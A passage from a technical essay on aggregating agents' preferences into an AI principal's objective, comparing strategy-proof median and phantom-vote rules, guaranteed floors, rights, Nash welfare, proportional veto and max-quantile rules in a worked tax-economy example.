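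The weight on total output, $\eta$, is the agents' average selfishness, and the rest of the weight goes to the smallest individual harvest. Each agent's selfishness is a random draw between 0 and 1. The average of seven such draws falls between about 0.29 and 0.71 in 95 per cent of cases, so most of these simulated societies end up with a similar compromise between the two objectives.

A larger problem is that selfishness doesn't determine which weight benefits an agent, as the selfish but poor agent A showed. The rule also misclassifies unselfish agents. A completely unselfish agent's reward is the sum of the apples held by everyone it can see, which is close to the utilitarian goal, yet the rule counts this agent as a vote for the egalitarian one.

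In this simple version no agent can lie, because the rule uses the selfishness values directly. If agents reported their own values, each could move $\eta$ by up to one seventh, and any agent that wanted $\eta$ to be higher than the current average would do best to report 1.

### Averaging the reports

The tax economy shows how far such exaggeration can go. The agents choose the weight $h$ on total utility, with $1-h$ on the lowest utility, and the principal then sets $t = 3(1-h)/(7+13h)$. Each agent's favourite tax rate therefore corresponds to an ideal weight.

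| Agent | Favourite tax rate | Ideal weight | Report when everyone exaggerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.43 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| F | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If everyone reports honestly, the average is 0.475 and the tax is about 0.12. That weight is too high for C, which can pull the average down to 0.42 by reporting 0. B has the same reason to report 0, and the average settles at 0.4, with a tax of about 0.15. C would still like a lower weight but can't report less than 0, and D and F would like a higher one but were already reporting 1.

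Exaggeration helps the poorer agents here because B and C had room to exaggerate and D and F had none. With different ideal weights, it could just as easily help the rich. To exaggerate, an agent only needs to know whether the average is above or below its ideal.

Suppose the designer takes the median of the five reports instead. It is 0.29, C's ideal, which gives a tax of 0.20.

| Rule | Weight | Tax rate | A's utility | C's utility | F's utility |
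|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, honest reports | 0.475 | 0.12 | 0.81 | 1.58 | 4.30 |
| Average, exaggerated reports | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.87 | 1.59 | 4.14 |
| Median | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.96 | 1.60 | 3.84 |

Under the median, no agent can gain by misreporting, because an honest report gets it the best weight on its menu, the range of weights it can reach given the other four reports. F's menu runs from 0.09 to 0.29, and its honest report of 1 gets it 0.29, the weight it likes best in that range. A's menu runs from 0.29 to 1, and its honest report of 0 also gets it 0.29, the best it can do. Under the average, C can gain by misreporting, because its menu runs from 0.42 to 0.62 and its honest report gets it 0.475 when it would prefer 0.42.

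Strategy-proofness removes the reason to lie, but an agent can still honestly report a weight that is bad for it. Under the median rule, such a mistake has a large effect when the middle voter makes it. If C miscalculates and asks for 0.6, the median becomes 0.6 and the tax drops to 0.08, while the same mistake would move the average by only 0.06.

### Moulin's phantom votes

The median is one of a family of strategy-proof rules for choosing a point on a line, which Hervé Moulin characterised in 1980. Suppose $n$ voters have single-peaked preferences over the points. Moulin considered rules that treat all voters alike, are strategy-proof, and never pick a point when everyone would prefer another. He proved that these are exactly the rules that take the median of the voters' $n$ favourites and $n-1$ fixed numbers. They also resist groups of voters who coordinate their lies. *Preference Restrictions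 in Computational Social Choice* (2022) presents the theorem along with later results.

Economists call the fixed numbers *phantoms* because they work like ballots from extra voters who never change their votes. With five agents there are four phantoms, and the designer can choose a rule by setting their values.

| Phantoms | Weight | Tax rate | How the rule works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.29 | 0.20 | Plain median |
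| 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.15 | Influence in proportion to numbers |
| 0.5 four times | 0.50 | 0.11 | Stays at 0.5 unless all five agents want to move the same way |
| 0 four times | 0 | 0.43 | The lowest report always wins |
| 1 four times | 1 | 0 | The highest report always wins |

All five rules are strategy-proof, yet the taxes they produce range from 0 to 43 per cent. The designer should therefore place the phantoms before seeing any ballots. A designer who wants firm limits can use $n+1$ phantoms. If the lowest of the six is at 0.1 and the highest at 0.9, the weight must stay within that range, but the rule may then overrule voters who unanimously want a weight of 0 or 1.

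Evenly spaced phantoms can give a minority a share of the weight equal to its share of the voters. Suppose four voters report 0 and one reports 1. The plain median is 0, so the fifth voter's report has no effect. With phantoms at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the nine numbers in order are 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The median is now 0.2, so the objective backed by a fifth of the voters gets a fifth of the weight. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (2019) calls a rule proportional if it always divides the weight by share of voters when each voter wants all of it on one objective or the other. For two objectives, evenly spaced phantoms give the only proportional rule that is also strategy-proof, treats voters alike and never jumps when a report changes slightly.

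These evenly spaced phantoms give 0.4 in the tax economy, the same weight as the average of exaggerated reports. The weights match because, when everyone exaggerates, voters who want more than the result report 1 and those who want less report 0, so the average equals the share of voters who want more. The phantoms produce that same result from honest reports. Régis Renault and Alain Trannoy proposed averaging in 2005 as a way to protect minorities, and the phantoms keep that protection without requiring voters to misreport.

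*New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (2021) shows that the same rule has the highest expected total welfare of all strategy-proof rules if each voter's loss grows with the square of the distance from their ideal and every ideal is equally likely. The agents of the tax economy don't fit these assumptions very well, since F loses far more than C from a change of the same size.

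The "proportional" rule, which uses evenly spaced phantoms, guarantees less than its name may suggest. If $k$ of the $n$ voters report 1, the weight can't fall below $k/n$, and if $k$ report 0, it can't rise above $1-k/n$. A minority at either extreme does better than under the plain median only when the majority wants a weight beyond that limit. For example, if four voters want 0.29 and one wants 1, the rule gives 0.29, which is already above the minimum of 0.2, so the fifth voter has no effect.

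Moulin's theorem also depends on single-peaked preferences. *Facility Location Games with Scaling Effects* (2024) studies voters whose utility depends on both the chosen location and their distance from it, which can give them more than one peak. In that setting, no rule with phantoms in at least two different places is strategy-proof, including the plain median. For example, two voters report 0 and 0.5, and a third likes 1 best, 0 second and 0.5 least. If the third voter honestly reports 1, the median is 0.5, so they do better by falsely reporting 0, which moves the median to 0.

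In the apple-picking game, the best tax schedule might switch from taxing the top bracket to taxing the middle one and back as the weight $\eta$ rises, so an agent's utility could fall and then rise again. A designer can check for this by plotting each agent's utility against $\eta$ before relying on a median.

### Proportional weight and unequal gains

A minority that gets its full share of the weight may still get much more or much less than that share of the possible benefit. Suppose A, B, C and D all report 0 because they believe in equality, and F reports 1. Evenly spaced phantoms give a weight of 0.2. F gets 2.61 at a weight of 0 and 5.00 at a weight of 1. At 0.2, the tax is 0.25 and F gets 3.56, so with a fifth of the votes F gets 40 per cent of its possible gain.

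If A alone reports 0 and the other four report 1, the weight is 0.8 and the tax is only 0.03, so A gets 15 per cent of its possible gain. Changing the units of the formula changes what every weight means and reverses the advantage.

| Formula | F's share of its possible gain when F stands alone | A's share of its possible gain when A stands alone |
|---|---|---|
| Total and lowest utility | 40% | 15% |
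| Average and lowest utility | 12% | 52% |
| Both goals rescaled from 0 to 1 | 19% | 36% |

The voting rule and the share of votes are the same in every cell. Rescaling comes closest to proportional benefits for F but still gives A nearly twice its share, because the first few points of tax help A more than later ones do. An assessor therefore has to measure utilities as well as weights to tell whether a minority gets its fair share.

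### Strategic averaging with a minority

Minorities seem to do fairly well under averaging in the tax economy, but Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion about a similar method. They start from the Moral Machine, an online survey in which millions of people judged whom a self-driving car should sacrifice in an unavoidable accident. Other researchers had proposed representing each participant's judgments as a list of weights on the victims' features, averaging the lists, and programming the car to follow the average.

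Feffer and his co-authors reduce this to two groups, each unanimous, and the minority makes up a share $\alpha$ of the population. Each group's weights form an arrow of length 1, and the car follows the direction of the averaged arrow. They then ask how often the minority gets its way when the groups disagree, assuming that cases come equally from all directions.

Even when both groups are honest, the minority wins less than its share of these disputes. If the arrows are an angle $\varphi$ apart, the averaged arrow lies at an angle $\psi$ from the majority's, where

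$$\tan\psi = \frac{\alpha\sin\varphi}{1-\alpha+\alpha\cos\varphi},$$

and the minority wins a fraction $\psi/\varphi$ of the disputes. A minority of 20 per cent whose arrow is at right angles to the majority's wins about 16 per cent of them. If the angle is 150 degrees, it wins only 6 per cent, so the minority loses most heavily when the groups disagree most.

With strategic reports the minority does even worse. It can pull the average away from the majority's report by at most an angle whose sine is $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$, or 14.5 degrees for a minority of 20 per cent. But the majority can turn its own report by the same angle in the other direction, which brings the average back to what it wants. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute whenever the two groups reach a stable pair of reports. If the groups are almost directly opposed and similar in size, no stable pair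 exists, and each keeps wanting to change its report in response to the other. The researchers argue informally that members don't have to coordinate, as long as each knows the direction of the average and the sizes of the groups.

The tax economy seems to protect the minority better because its scale has ends. An arrow can turn either way, so the majority always has room to compensate, but a voter who has already reported 0 on the tax scale can go no lower. This protection disappears when the majority wants a value in the middle. If four voters want 0.29 and one reports 1, the four can each report about 0.11 to bring the average to 0.29.

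### Drawing one ballot at random

Feffer and colleagues consider an alternative called *random dictatorship*, a lottery that draws one voter at random and does what that voter asked for. Voters have no reason to lie, because a ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then it alone decides the outcome. A minority of 20 per cent gets its way 20 per cent of the time, whether its demands are moderate or extreme. Gibbard proved in 1977 that, if voters may have any preferences, no other strategy-proof lottery always picks the option that everyone ranks first when there is one.

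Gibbard found such rules "unattractive" because they leave too much to chance and count only one ballot. Feffer and colleagues cite Richard Zeckhauser's doubt that one person's preferences should settle momentous social decisions. They also raise the concern that people may not accept a stranger's judgement as fair, even if everyone had the same chance of being drawn.

The uncertainty leaves most agents in the tax economy worse off. When the lottery draws one agent to set the weight, the tax is 0.43, 0.33 or 0.20 with a probability of one fifth each, and zero with a probability of two fifths. A's expected utility is 0.84, compared with a certain 0.96 under the median. B, C and D also do worse on average than under the median, and only F does slightly better, with 3.91 against 3.84. Extra copies of an agent make the problem worse because each copy has its own chance of being drawn.

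### More than two goals

Suppose the agents also want to preserve the orchard, and must set weights for total output, the smallest harvest and the number of apples left on the trees. Extending the median rule by taking the median of each weight separately can leave the principal with nothing to maximise. For example, if three voters each put the full weight on a different goal, all three medians are 0.

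Researchers have fixed this for budgets by moving all the phantom votes simultaneously until the shares add up to one. Voters then have no reason to misreport if they judge a budget by adding up how far each share is from their ideal. Agents who care about the resulting taxes may judge the weights quite differently, so this guarantee may not cover them.

Separate votes stay safe from misreporting when preferences are *separable*, which means that what a voter wants on one question doesn't depend on the answers to the others. The Stanford chapter on aggregation states this as a theorem for yes-or-no questions, but notes that such voting can produce a package that everyone likes less than another. It also says that the goals of AI training are probably not separable, because a very helpful answer may carry some risk of harm. Total output and the smallest harvest are linked in the same way,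 since a tax that raises one can lower the other. Separate medians can also disadvantage minorities. In Feffer and colleagues' two-group model, the majority wins every dispute even if everyone is honest.

Recent work on language models deals with many dimensions at once. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way to fit these models to people's preferences, labellers compare pairs of answers, and training turns their choices into a reward. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that a single dishonest labeller can almost completely ruin the result of one existing method by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody cares about.

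They also use the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to show that, with $k$ labellers, any strategy-proof method can end up with as little as $1/k$ of the best possible total welfare. For five labellers that would be a fifth, whereas the median in the tax economy reaches 9.6 out of 10. The worst case is lower because the theorem covers every possible pattern of preferences, including those that don't fit on a single line.

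Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore settle for a method that makes honesty only approximately optimal for labellers. It estimates each labeller's weights separately, takes the median of each weight, and chooses the policy that does best under cautious assumptions about estimation errors. The possible gain from lying falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons per labeller, so four times as many comparisons halve it. The guarantee assumes that the model can adjust each feature of its behaviour independently. A principal that has to trade total output against the smallest harvest can't do that, so the guarantee doesn't apply to a vote on welfare weights.

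Wojtowicz and colleagues find that ordinary RLHF can be strategy-proof if labellers answer without random errors and the questions in training match those in use. Under these conditions, the trained model behaves on average as if it drew a labeller at random for each question. The two results are compatible because a labeller who can only pick one of two answers cannot exaggerate, while methods that estimate how strongly each person feels can be swayed by exaggeration.

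The same mathematics allows a single model to implement a random dictatorship without an actual lottery. The model's varied answers give each person the same expected welfare as the draw would, because the model answers many separate questions and each person's welfare is a sum over them. A tax rate, however, is a single decision. If the principal replaced the lottery over five tax rates with their average of 0.19, agents would again have a reason to exaggerate.

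Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that a random dictatorship can lose almost all of the achievable welfare. The worst case arises when a small group cares intensely about something on which nearly everyone else leans slightly the other way, because the randomly chosen voter almost always shares the majority's mild preference. They didn't find this pattern in real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model answers, and the loss of total welfare was limited. But the random dictatorship left some of the 2,387 people who had judged language-model answers worse off than a model that chose between answers by coin toss.

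## Protecting minorities within a single vote

A strategy-proof rule gives a majority no reason to lie, but an honest majority can still decide the outcome without regard for the minority. If C in the tax economy came to oppose taxes on principle and voted as D does, any majority rule would set no tax and leave A with a utility of 0.50. Phantom votes can limit the majority's control when voters report a weight. Other types of ballot have other safeguards, which differ considerably in whom they protect and how much everyone else gives up.

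### Requiring more than a majority

Suppose the tax starts at zero and changes only if four of the five agents agree on a new rate. A, B and C want a tax, but they have only three votes, so the rate stays at zero. This four-fifths rule protects D and F but not A, the poorest agent.

A different starting rate would protect someone else. If the tax starts at 0.43, B, C, D and F all vote for a cut, and A can't stop them. They could agree to cut it to any rate above 0.24, because at 0.24 B would be no better off than at 0.43. But once the rate is anywhere between 0 and 0.33, no proposal can get four votes, so the rate stays where it is. Under simple majority voting, only 0.20 is stable in this way. The same thing happens in a vote on the objectives U, N and E. Every contest between two of them ends three to two, so no alternative can get the four votes needed to replace the default, and the designer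 effectively chooses the objective by setting the default.

A group's size decides whether it can block a change, however much the group stands to lose. With 100 agents and a four-fifths threshold, 21 agents can block a change but 20 can't. The threshold also doesn't limit what a large enough majority may do, such as the removal of agents in Emergence World.

A supermajority requirement makes more sense as a way to protect another safeguard. If the agents already have a guaranteed minimum, and abolishing it takes four votes out of five, A and B can keep it by both voting against abolition.

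### Guaranteed minimums

With a utility floor, the agents still vote on the objective and the principal maximises the winning one, but only among policies that keep every agent $i$ at or above its floor $f_i$ ($u_i(\phi,\pi) \ge f_i$).

Suppose the utilitarian objective has won the vote and the designer has promised everyone the same minimum. A is the worst off at every tax rate, so the principal sets the lowest tax that brings A up to that minimum.

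| Floor | Tax rate | F's utility | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5.00 | 10.00 |
| 0.75 | 0.09 | 4.45 | 9.91 |
| 1.00 | 0.23 | 3.69 | 9.49 |
| 1.10 | 0.32 | 3.19 | 8.99 |
| 8/7 (the highest possible) | 0.43 | 2.61 | 8.16 |

Raising the floor A from 0.50 to 0.75 lowers total utility by less than 0.1, while the last 0.04 increase lowers it by more than 0.8. At the highest possible floor, only the egalitarian tax rate is left, so the vote no longer matters.

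Different promises to different agents can contradict each other. If the designer guarantees A 1.00 and F 4.00, keeping the promise to A requires a tax of at least 0.23, and keeping the promise to F requires a tax of at most 0.17. A designer can check in advance whether promises conflict in an economy with five agents and one tax, but often not in one where the principal can learn what each policy does only by trying it.

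*Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandits with Minimum Reward Guarantee Fairness* (2025) studies learning with a guaranteed minimum reward for each agent. It measures lost welfare and broken guarantees separately, because a learner that breaks the guarantees can produce more total welfare than the best policy that keeps them.

The designer also has to say whether a guarantee holds on average or in every run. Suppose that in half of all runs one agent gets 9 apples and another gets 1, and in the other half the amounts are reversed. Both agents average 5 apples, but in every run one of them gets only 1. Kim and colleagues describe the same choice for welfare formulas, which a principal can apply either to the agents' average returns or to each run before averaging. Using average returns suits a policy that runs many times for the same agents, but an agent that takes part in only one run needs the formula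 applied to each run.

### Rights and the liberal paradox

A right protects an agent's power to decide some matter, whatever the effect on anyone's utility. For example, each agent might have the right to decide whether to work on a rest day. Sen proved in 1970 that even rights this small can conflict with the weak Pareto condition, which requires society to prefer one option to another whenever everyone does. Economists call this the liberal paradox.

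Suppose two neighbours, L and M, face three possible outcomes: nobody works on the rest day, only L works, or only M works. L would most like nobody to work, but would rather work than watch M enjoy breaking the rule. M thinks the rest day is silly. Its first choice is for L to get over its scruples and work, its second is to work itself, and its last is for nobody to work.

"Nobody works" and "L works" differ only in what L does, so L has the right to decide between them, and L chooses to rest. M has the same right over "nobody works" and "M works", and chooses to work. But both neighbours prefer "L works" to "M works". If the rule respects both rights and the shared preference, each outcome loses to another, so no outcome wins.

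The neighbours could make a deal in which L works and M rests. Both would gain, but someone would have to enforce it, because L would still rather stay at home when the day came. The designer could also decide that preferences about other people's conduct don't count. This wouldn't remove every conflict, because some arise even when nobody wants to meddle. If every apple picker has the right to pick as much as it likes, the pickers may strip the orchard even though all of them would prefer a limit.

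Broader rights can even clash with each other. Gibbard pointed out in 1974 that if one person wants to match a neighbour and the neighbour wants to be different, one of them will always want to change.

A designer can't rely on a welfare formula to protect rights. If each neighbour is free to decide, the outcome is "M works", but both have higher utility when L works, so a principal that maximises U, N or E will never choose "M works". To protect rights, the designer has to write them as limits on the principal's policy and accept that everyone may sometimes prefer a different outcome.

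### Egalitarian and Nash objectives

The designer can also build protection into the objective. The egalitarian objective protects the worst off, however much others lose. When the tax rises from 0.40 to 0.43, A gains 0.003 and F loses 0.15, yet the egalitarian principal still raises the tax. F is also a minority of one, but this objective does not protect F as long as F stays richer than A.

The Nash objective is a compromise between the utilitarian and egalitarian objectives. This is clearest when a principal divides its time. Suppose four agents benefit only when the principal tends the orchard, a fifth benefits only when it repairs houses, and an hour of the work they benefit from is worth the same to each of them. A utilitarian principal spends all its time on the orchard, while an egalitarian one spends half its time on repairs, which benefit only one agent. A Nash principal that spends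 a share $p$ of its time on the orchard maximises the product of the agents' benefits, $p^4(1-p)$. This gives $p = 4/5$, so it spends one fifth of its time on repairs, in proportion to the number of agents who benefit from them.

This is a special case of a more general guarantee. When the principal can mix options freely, no group with a share $\alpha$ of the agents could take a share $\alpha$ of the time, use it as it liked, and make all its members better off than under the Nash mixture. Economists say that such a mixture is in the *core*. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) uses this property to write statements on behalf of a group. It finds the mixture of candidate texts that maximises the sum of the logarithms of the members' expected utilities, which is equivalent to the Nash objective.

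A lone agent among five is therefore guaranteed at least a fifth of its best possible utility. This guarantee is weak in the tax economy, where a fifth of F's best is 1.00 and even the egalitarian tax leaves F with 2.61. At the Nash rate, A gets 87 per cent of its best possible utility and F gets 75 per cent, but these percentages are specific to this example and are not guaranteed in general.

Rescaling an agent's utility does not change the outcome that the Nash objective selects, but adding a constant can. Adding 10 to everybody's utility lowers the Nash tax from 0.22 to 0.07, because A's gains become smaller relative to A's total utility. A designer might add such a constant to keep all the utilities positive, as the formula requires, and weaken the protection of the poor without noticing.

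### Letting groups strike out options

*Computing the proportional veto core* (Ianovski and Kondratev, 2020) starts with an example in which 100 people choose among three options. Sixty rank them $a$, $b$, $c$, and forty rank them $b$, $c$, $a$. If the options are meeting times, $b$ seems best because nearly everyone can come. If they are presidential candidates, the case for $a$ is stronger, because 60 per cent of the public would constantly oppose $b$. If they are terms for ending an armed conflict, $a$ would probably fail, because forty people consider it the worst result. When avoiding that kind of failure matters most, it makes sense to ask voters which options they can't accept.

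In 1978 the economist Dennis Mueller proposed *voting by veto*. Each voter makes one proposal, and the status quo is also an option. The voters then take turns striking out the remaining option they like least. There is one more option than there are voters, so one option remains, and it is nobody's last choice.

Five agents and six tax rates fit this procedure. These are the agents' utilities:

| Agent | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
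|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.96 | 1.09 | 1.14 | 1.13 |
| B | 1.00 | 1.17 | 1.28 | 1.33 | 1.32 | 1.25 |
| C | 1.50 | 1.58 | 1.60 | 1.58 | 1.50 | 1.38 |
| D | 2.00 | 1.98 | 1.92 | 1.82 | 1.68 | 1.50 |
| F | 5.00 | 4.41 | 3.84 | 3.29 | 2.76 | 2.25 |

A strikes 0, and B then strikes 0.1, which it finds the worst of what is left. C strikes 0.5, D strikes 0.4 and F strikes 0.3, which leaves 0.2.

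The order matters, however. If the agents go in reverse, F strikes 0.5, D strikes 0.4, C strikes 0, B strikes 0.1, and A, choosing last, strikes 0.2 and leaves 0.3. C could prevent this by lying. If C strikes 0.3 instead of 0, B and A will strike 0 and 0.1, and C gets its favourite rate, 0.2. Voting by veto is therefore not strategy-proof.

Hervé Moulin, who also characterised the phantom rules, removed the dependence on order in 1981 by giving vetoes to groups. With $n$ voters and $m$ options, a group $T$ can veto

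$$v(T) = \left\lceil \frac{m\,|T|}{n} \right\rceil - 1$$

options, where the brackets mean rounding up. The group blocks an option if all its members prefer the same $m - v(T)$ other options to it. The *proportional veto core* contains every option that no group can block. Moulin proved that it is never empty, and that no scheme that treats voters alike can exclude more options and still be sure of leaving one.

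With six rates and five agents, $k$ agents can veto $k$ rates. A alone blocks 0. A and B together block 0.1, because both prefer the four higher rates. D alone blocks 0.5, and D and F together block 0.4. No group can block 0.2 or 0.3, so these two form the core, and the order in which agents strike rates only decides which of the two wins. Ianovski and Kondratev avoid choosing an order by letting all voters wear down their least favourite options at the same time and at equal speed. In the tax economy, the last rate left is 0.2.

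The veto makes a bigger difference if C turns against taxes and votes like D. A majority then wants a rate of 0, but A can still block 0, and A and B can still block 0.1. The three opponents of taxes can block 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. That leaves only 0.2, which gives A 0.96, almost twice what it would get under majority rule.

### When the veto protects nobody

Under the proportional veto, a group can veto one option out of $m$ only if it contains more than $1/m$ of the voters. With two options, a group needs more than half, so the rule is the same as majority rule. A and B would still lose the vote between the utilitarian and egalitarian objectives.

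With three objectives, two agents out of five can veto one. If C votes for its own interest again, A and B block U, D and F block E, and only the Nash objective remains. But with 100 agents, a minority would need 34 members to block one of three objectives. A designer who wants the veto to protect small groups has to put many options on the ballot.

The options also have to differ substantially. Suppose the designer lists the rates 0, 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.4. A and B veto 0 and 0.02, C vetoes 0.4, and D and F veto 0.08 and 0.06. The result is 0.04, which gives A only 0.61. Nobody has broken a rule, but the designer has made the poor use up their vetoes on nearly identical options.

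To veto an option, a group also has to agree on which options it prefers to that one. *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (2025) considers a stronger veto, which requires only that each member prefer sufficiently many options, even if the members prefer different ones. This stronger veto can eliminate every option. If one voter ranks the options $a$, $b$, $c$ and another ranks them $c$, $b$, $a$, each vetoes its last choice, and together they veto $b$ because each prefers another option to it.

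The ordinary veto may instead leave too many options. Ianovski and Kondratev show that with a large electorate and random rankings, half of the options survive on average. Another rule is then needed to choose among them, and it can favour the majority.

### The price of a stronger veto

*k-ApprovalVeto* (Kizilkaya and Kempe, 2025) analyses a family of voting rules that lets the designer choose how much veto power minorities have. Each voter gives one point to each of its $k$ favourite options, then has $k$ vetoes. A veto eliminates any options at the bottom of the voter's ballot that have no points left, then takes a point from the lowest-ranked option that remains. At $k=1$, only options with first-choice votes start with any points. At $k=m$, where $m$ is the number of options, all options start with the same score, and the possible winners are exactly the proportional veto core.

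To measure the cost, they assume that voters and options are points in some space and that a voter's loss is its distance from the winner. The rule sees only rankings, so it may pick an option whose total distance from the voters is larger than necessary. For five agents and six rates, the guarantees are:

| $k$ | Agents needed to block a rate they all like least | Worst-case total loss, compared with the best option |
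|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| 2 | 2 | 5 times |
| 3 | 2 | 7 times |
| 4 | 2 | 9 times |
| 5 | 1 | 11 times |
| 6 | 1 | 11 times |

No deterministic rule that uses only rankings can guarantee better than 3 times the best possible. At $k=1$ only a majority is sure of a veto, and a lone agent is sure of one only at $k=5$ or $k=6$. At $k=5$, the rate a lone agent likes least starts with at most four points, so the agent's own five vetoes are enough to remove it. The worst cases are far from the tax economy, where a rate of 0.2 reduces total utility by 4 per cent. For the worst-off voter, the bound is 3 times the best possible at every value of $k$, so a stronger veto does not improve it. Kizilkaya and Kempe leave this discrepancy as an open question.

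The weakest setting can also declare a tie between two options even when every voter prefers the same one. Rossi (2026), in *Regularizing the Veto Core*, corrects this by adding a tiny weight to every option. If the added weight shrinks as the number of voters grows, the worst case gets no worse. The full proportional veto does not have this problem, and Rossi notes that other researchers have already applied it to siting wind farms and managing spent nuclear fuel.

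### From lists to volumes

A principal that controls more than one tax rate has far too many possible policies to list on a ballot. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) therefore measures the volume of a set of policies instead of counting them. In its model, a single decision-maker moves through a set of states and chooses an action in each, and every agent has its own reward for each combination of state and action.

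Let $d(s,a)$ be the share of time that a policy spends in state $s$ taking action $a$. These shares can't be negative and they add up to 1. The decision-maker also has to enter each state as often as it leaves it, so that

$$\sum_a d(s,a) = \sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\, d(s',a') \quad \text{for every } s,$$

where $P(s \mid s',a')$ is the probability of moving to $s$ after taking action $a'$ in $s'$. Together, these conditions describe a *polytope*, a solid with flat sides, and each point in it stands for a policy.

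An agent's average reward is $\sum_{s,a} d(s,a)R_i(s,a)$. Since this is linear in $d$, a flat cut separates the policies the agent likes less than a given one from those it likes more. The agent's rank for a policy is the share of the polytope's volume on the worse side of the cut. If all of the agent's rewards double, the cut and the rank stay the same, so nobody has to compare one agent's utility with another's.

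Each agent in turn vetoes the remaining policies it likes least, removing slightly less than $1/n$ of the original volume. Some policies remain after the last agent's turn, and the algorithm picks the one with the highest total reward. That policy is in the proportional veto core, up to a small error that the designer can choose.

This gives a lone agent in a large population little protection, since it removes only 1 per cent of the policies if there are 100 agents. Alamdari and co-authors also study *quantile fairness*, which is based on the lowest rank that any agent gives the chosen policy. They prove that, however many agents there are, some policy ranks above at least $1/e$ of all policies, or about 37 per cent, in every agent's ranking. The proof relies on the fact that a flat cut through the centre of gravity of a convex solid leaves at least $1/e$ of the volume on each side. The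 policy at the polytope's centre of gravity therefore meets the guarantee for every agent.

No higher guarantee is possible in general. Suppose a principal divides its time among three chores, and each of three agents dislikes a different one. The policies form a triangle, and an equal split ranks above 4/9 of it for every agent. Any other split does worse for somebody. With more chores and more agents, the fraction falls towards $1/e$. (The published proof uses agents who each *like* a different action. An equal split would then rank above 5/9 of the triangle, so the example only works with the rewards reversed.)

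The centre of gravity is a poor choice in practice because it ignores what the agents want. Suppose the principal in the tax economy draws one of the six rates at random each year, and the agents see it before they work. The central policy draws each rate equally often, which gives A 0.93 and F 3.59 on average. All five agents do better under a constant rate of 0.2. Alamdari and colleagues therefore propose the *max-quantile* rule, which finds the highest rank that a policy can guarantee to every agent and then chooses the policy with the highest total reward among those that guarantee it.

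If every rate between 0 and 0.5 counts equally, max-quantile picks 0.25 in the tax economy. Half of the rates are lower, which is worse for A, and half are higher, which is worse for D and F. The next table compares max-quantile with the other safeguards when C votes against all taxes.

| Safeguard | Tax rate | A's utility | F's utility | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 0 | 0.50 | 5.00 | 10.00 |
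| Four-fifths rule, starting from 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 5.00 | 10.00 |
| Proportional veto on six rates | 0.20 | 0.96 | 3.84 | 9.60 |
| Nash objective | 0.22 | 0.99 | 3.73 | 9.52 |
| Utilitarian with a floor of 1.00 | 0.23 | 1.00 | 3.69 | 9.49 |
| Max-quantile on rates up to 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.03 | 3.56 | 9.38 |
| Egalitarian objective | 0.43 | 1.14 | 2.61 | 8.16 |

Four of the safeguards give similar results, though partly by luck. The Nash and floor results would change if the designer assigned different numbers to utility, and the veto and max-quantile results would change if the ballot offered different rates.

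### The warehouse experiment

Alamdari and colleagues tested their method on a monitoring problem with five warehouses. Each warehouse is in a normal, risky or incident stage, so there are 243 possible states. The decision-maker can inspect at most one warehouse at a time. An inspection returns a warehouse to normal, while the others may get worse. Agents lose reward when an incident occurs at a warehouse they care about and the decision-maker isn't inspecting it.

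The experiment compared six rules. Two of them, 80 and 90 per cent approval, choose the policy that the most agents rank above 80 or 90 per cent of all policies. The results are averages over ten random versions of the problem, first with five symmetric agents who each cared about one warehouse, then with ten agents who cared about random sets of warehouses. The Gini index measures inequality and is 0 when all agents do equally well. A higher Nash welfare is better.

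| Rule | Gini, 5 agents | Nash welfare, 5 agents | Gini, 10 agents | Nash welfare, 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.439 | 0.050 | 0.202 | 0.574 |
| Egalitarian | 0.286 | 0.221 | 0.213 | 0.466 |
| 80% approval | 0.123 | 0.519 | 0.135 | 0.674 |
| 90% approval | 0.079 | 0.529 | 0.126 | 0.675 |
| Borda count | 0.023 | 0.536 | 0.103 | 0.680 |
| Max-quantile | 0.019 | 0.536 | 0.063 | 0.647 |

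Max-quantile produced the most equal results in both settings, while the utilitarian rule almost ignored one agent. With ten agents, max-quantile's equality came with somewhat lower Nash welfare than the Borda count achieved.

The comparison puts the utilitarian and egalitarian rules at a disadvantage. The researchers multiplied each agent's penalties by a random factor between 0.25 and the number of agents. The two rules used these distorted rewards, but the table reports results after rescaling each agent's returns so that its worst policy scores 0 and its best scores 1. The experiment therefore shows how badly the two rules do when nobody knows the right scale, but it doesn't test them on rescaled rewards. It also omits the veto algorithm and any rule that maximises Nash welfare.

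### When the taxed agents respond

The polytope depends on fixed probabilities of moving from one state to another, but in an AI-run economy those probabilities depend on the agents' strategies, which change with the policy. Taxpayers, unlike a warehouse, change their behaviour when a new inspection plan is announced.

The method still works if the agents' response to each tax rate depends on that rate alone. The principal can then treat each rate and the response to it as one action, as in the yearly draw among six rates. But if agents save in low-tax years, or are still learning how to respond, the effect of a rate depends on the rates before it. The description of the state could include some of the relevant information, such as each agent's savings. The agents' changing strategies are much harder to include, and without them neither the $1/e$ guarantee nor the veto guarantee carries over.

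The decision-maker also has to know the probabilities. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) shows how to compute welfare objectives over the same kind of frequencies, but it also assumes full knowledge of the process. If a principal had learned only a rough model of the economy, the ranks would be only as accurate as that model.

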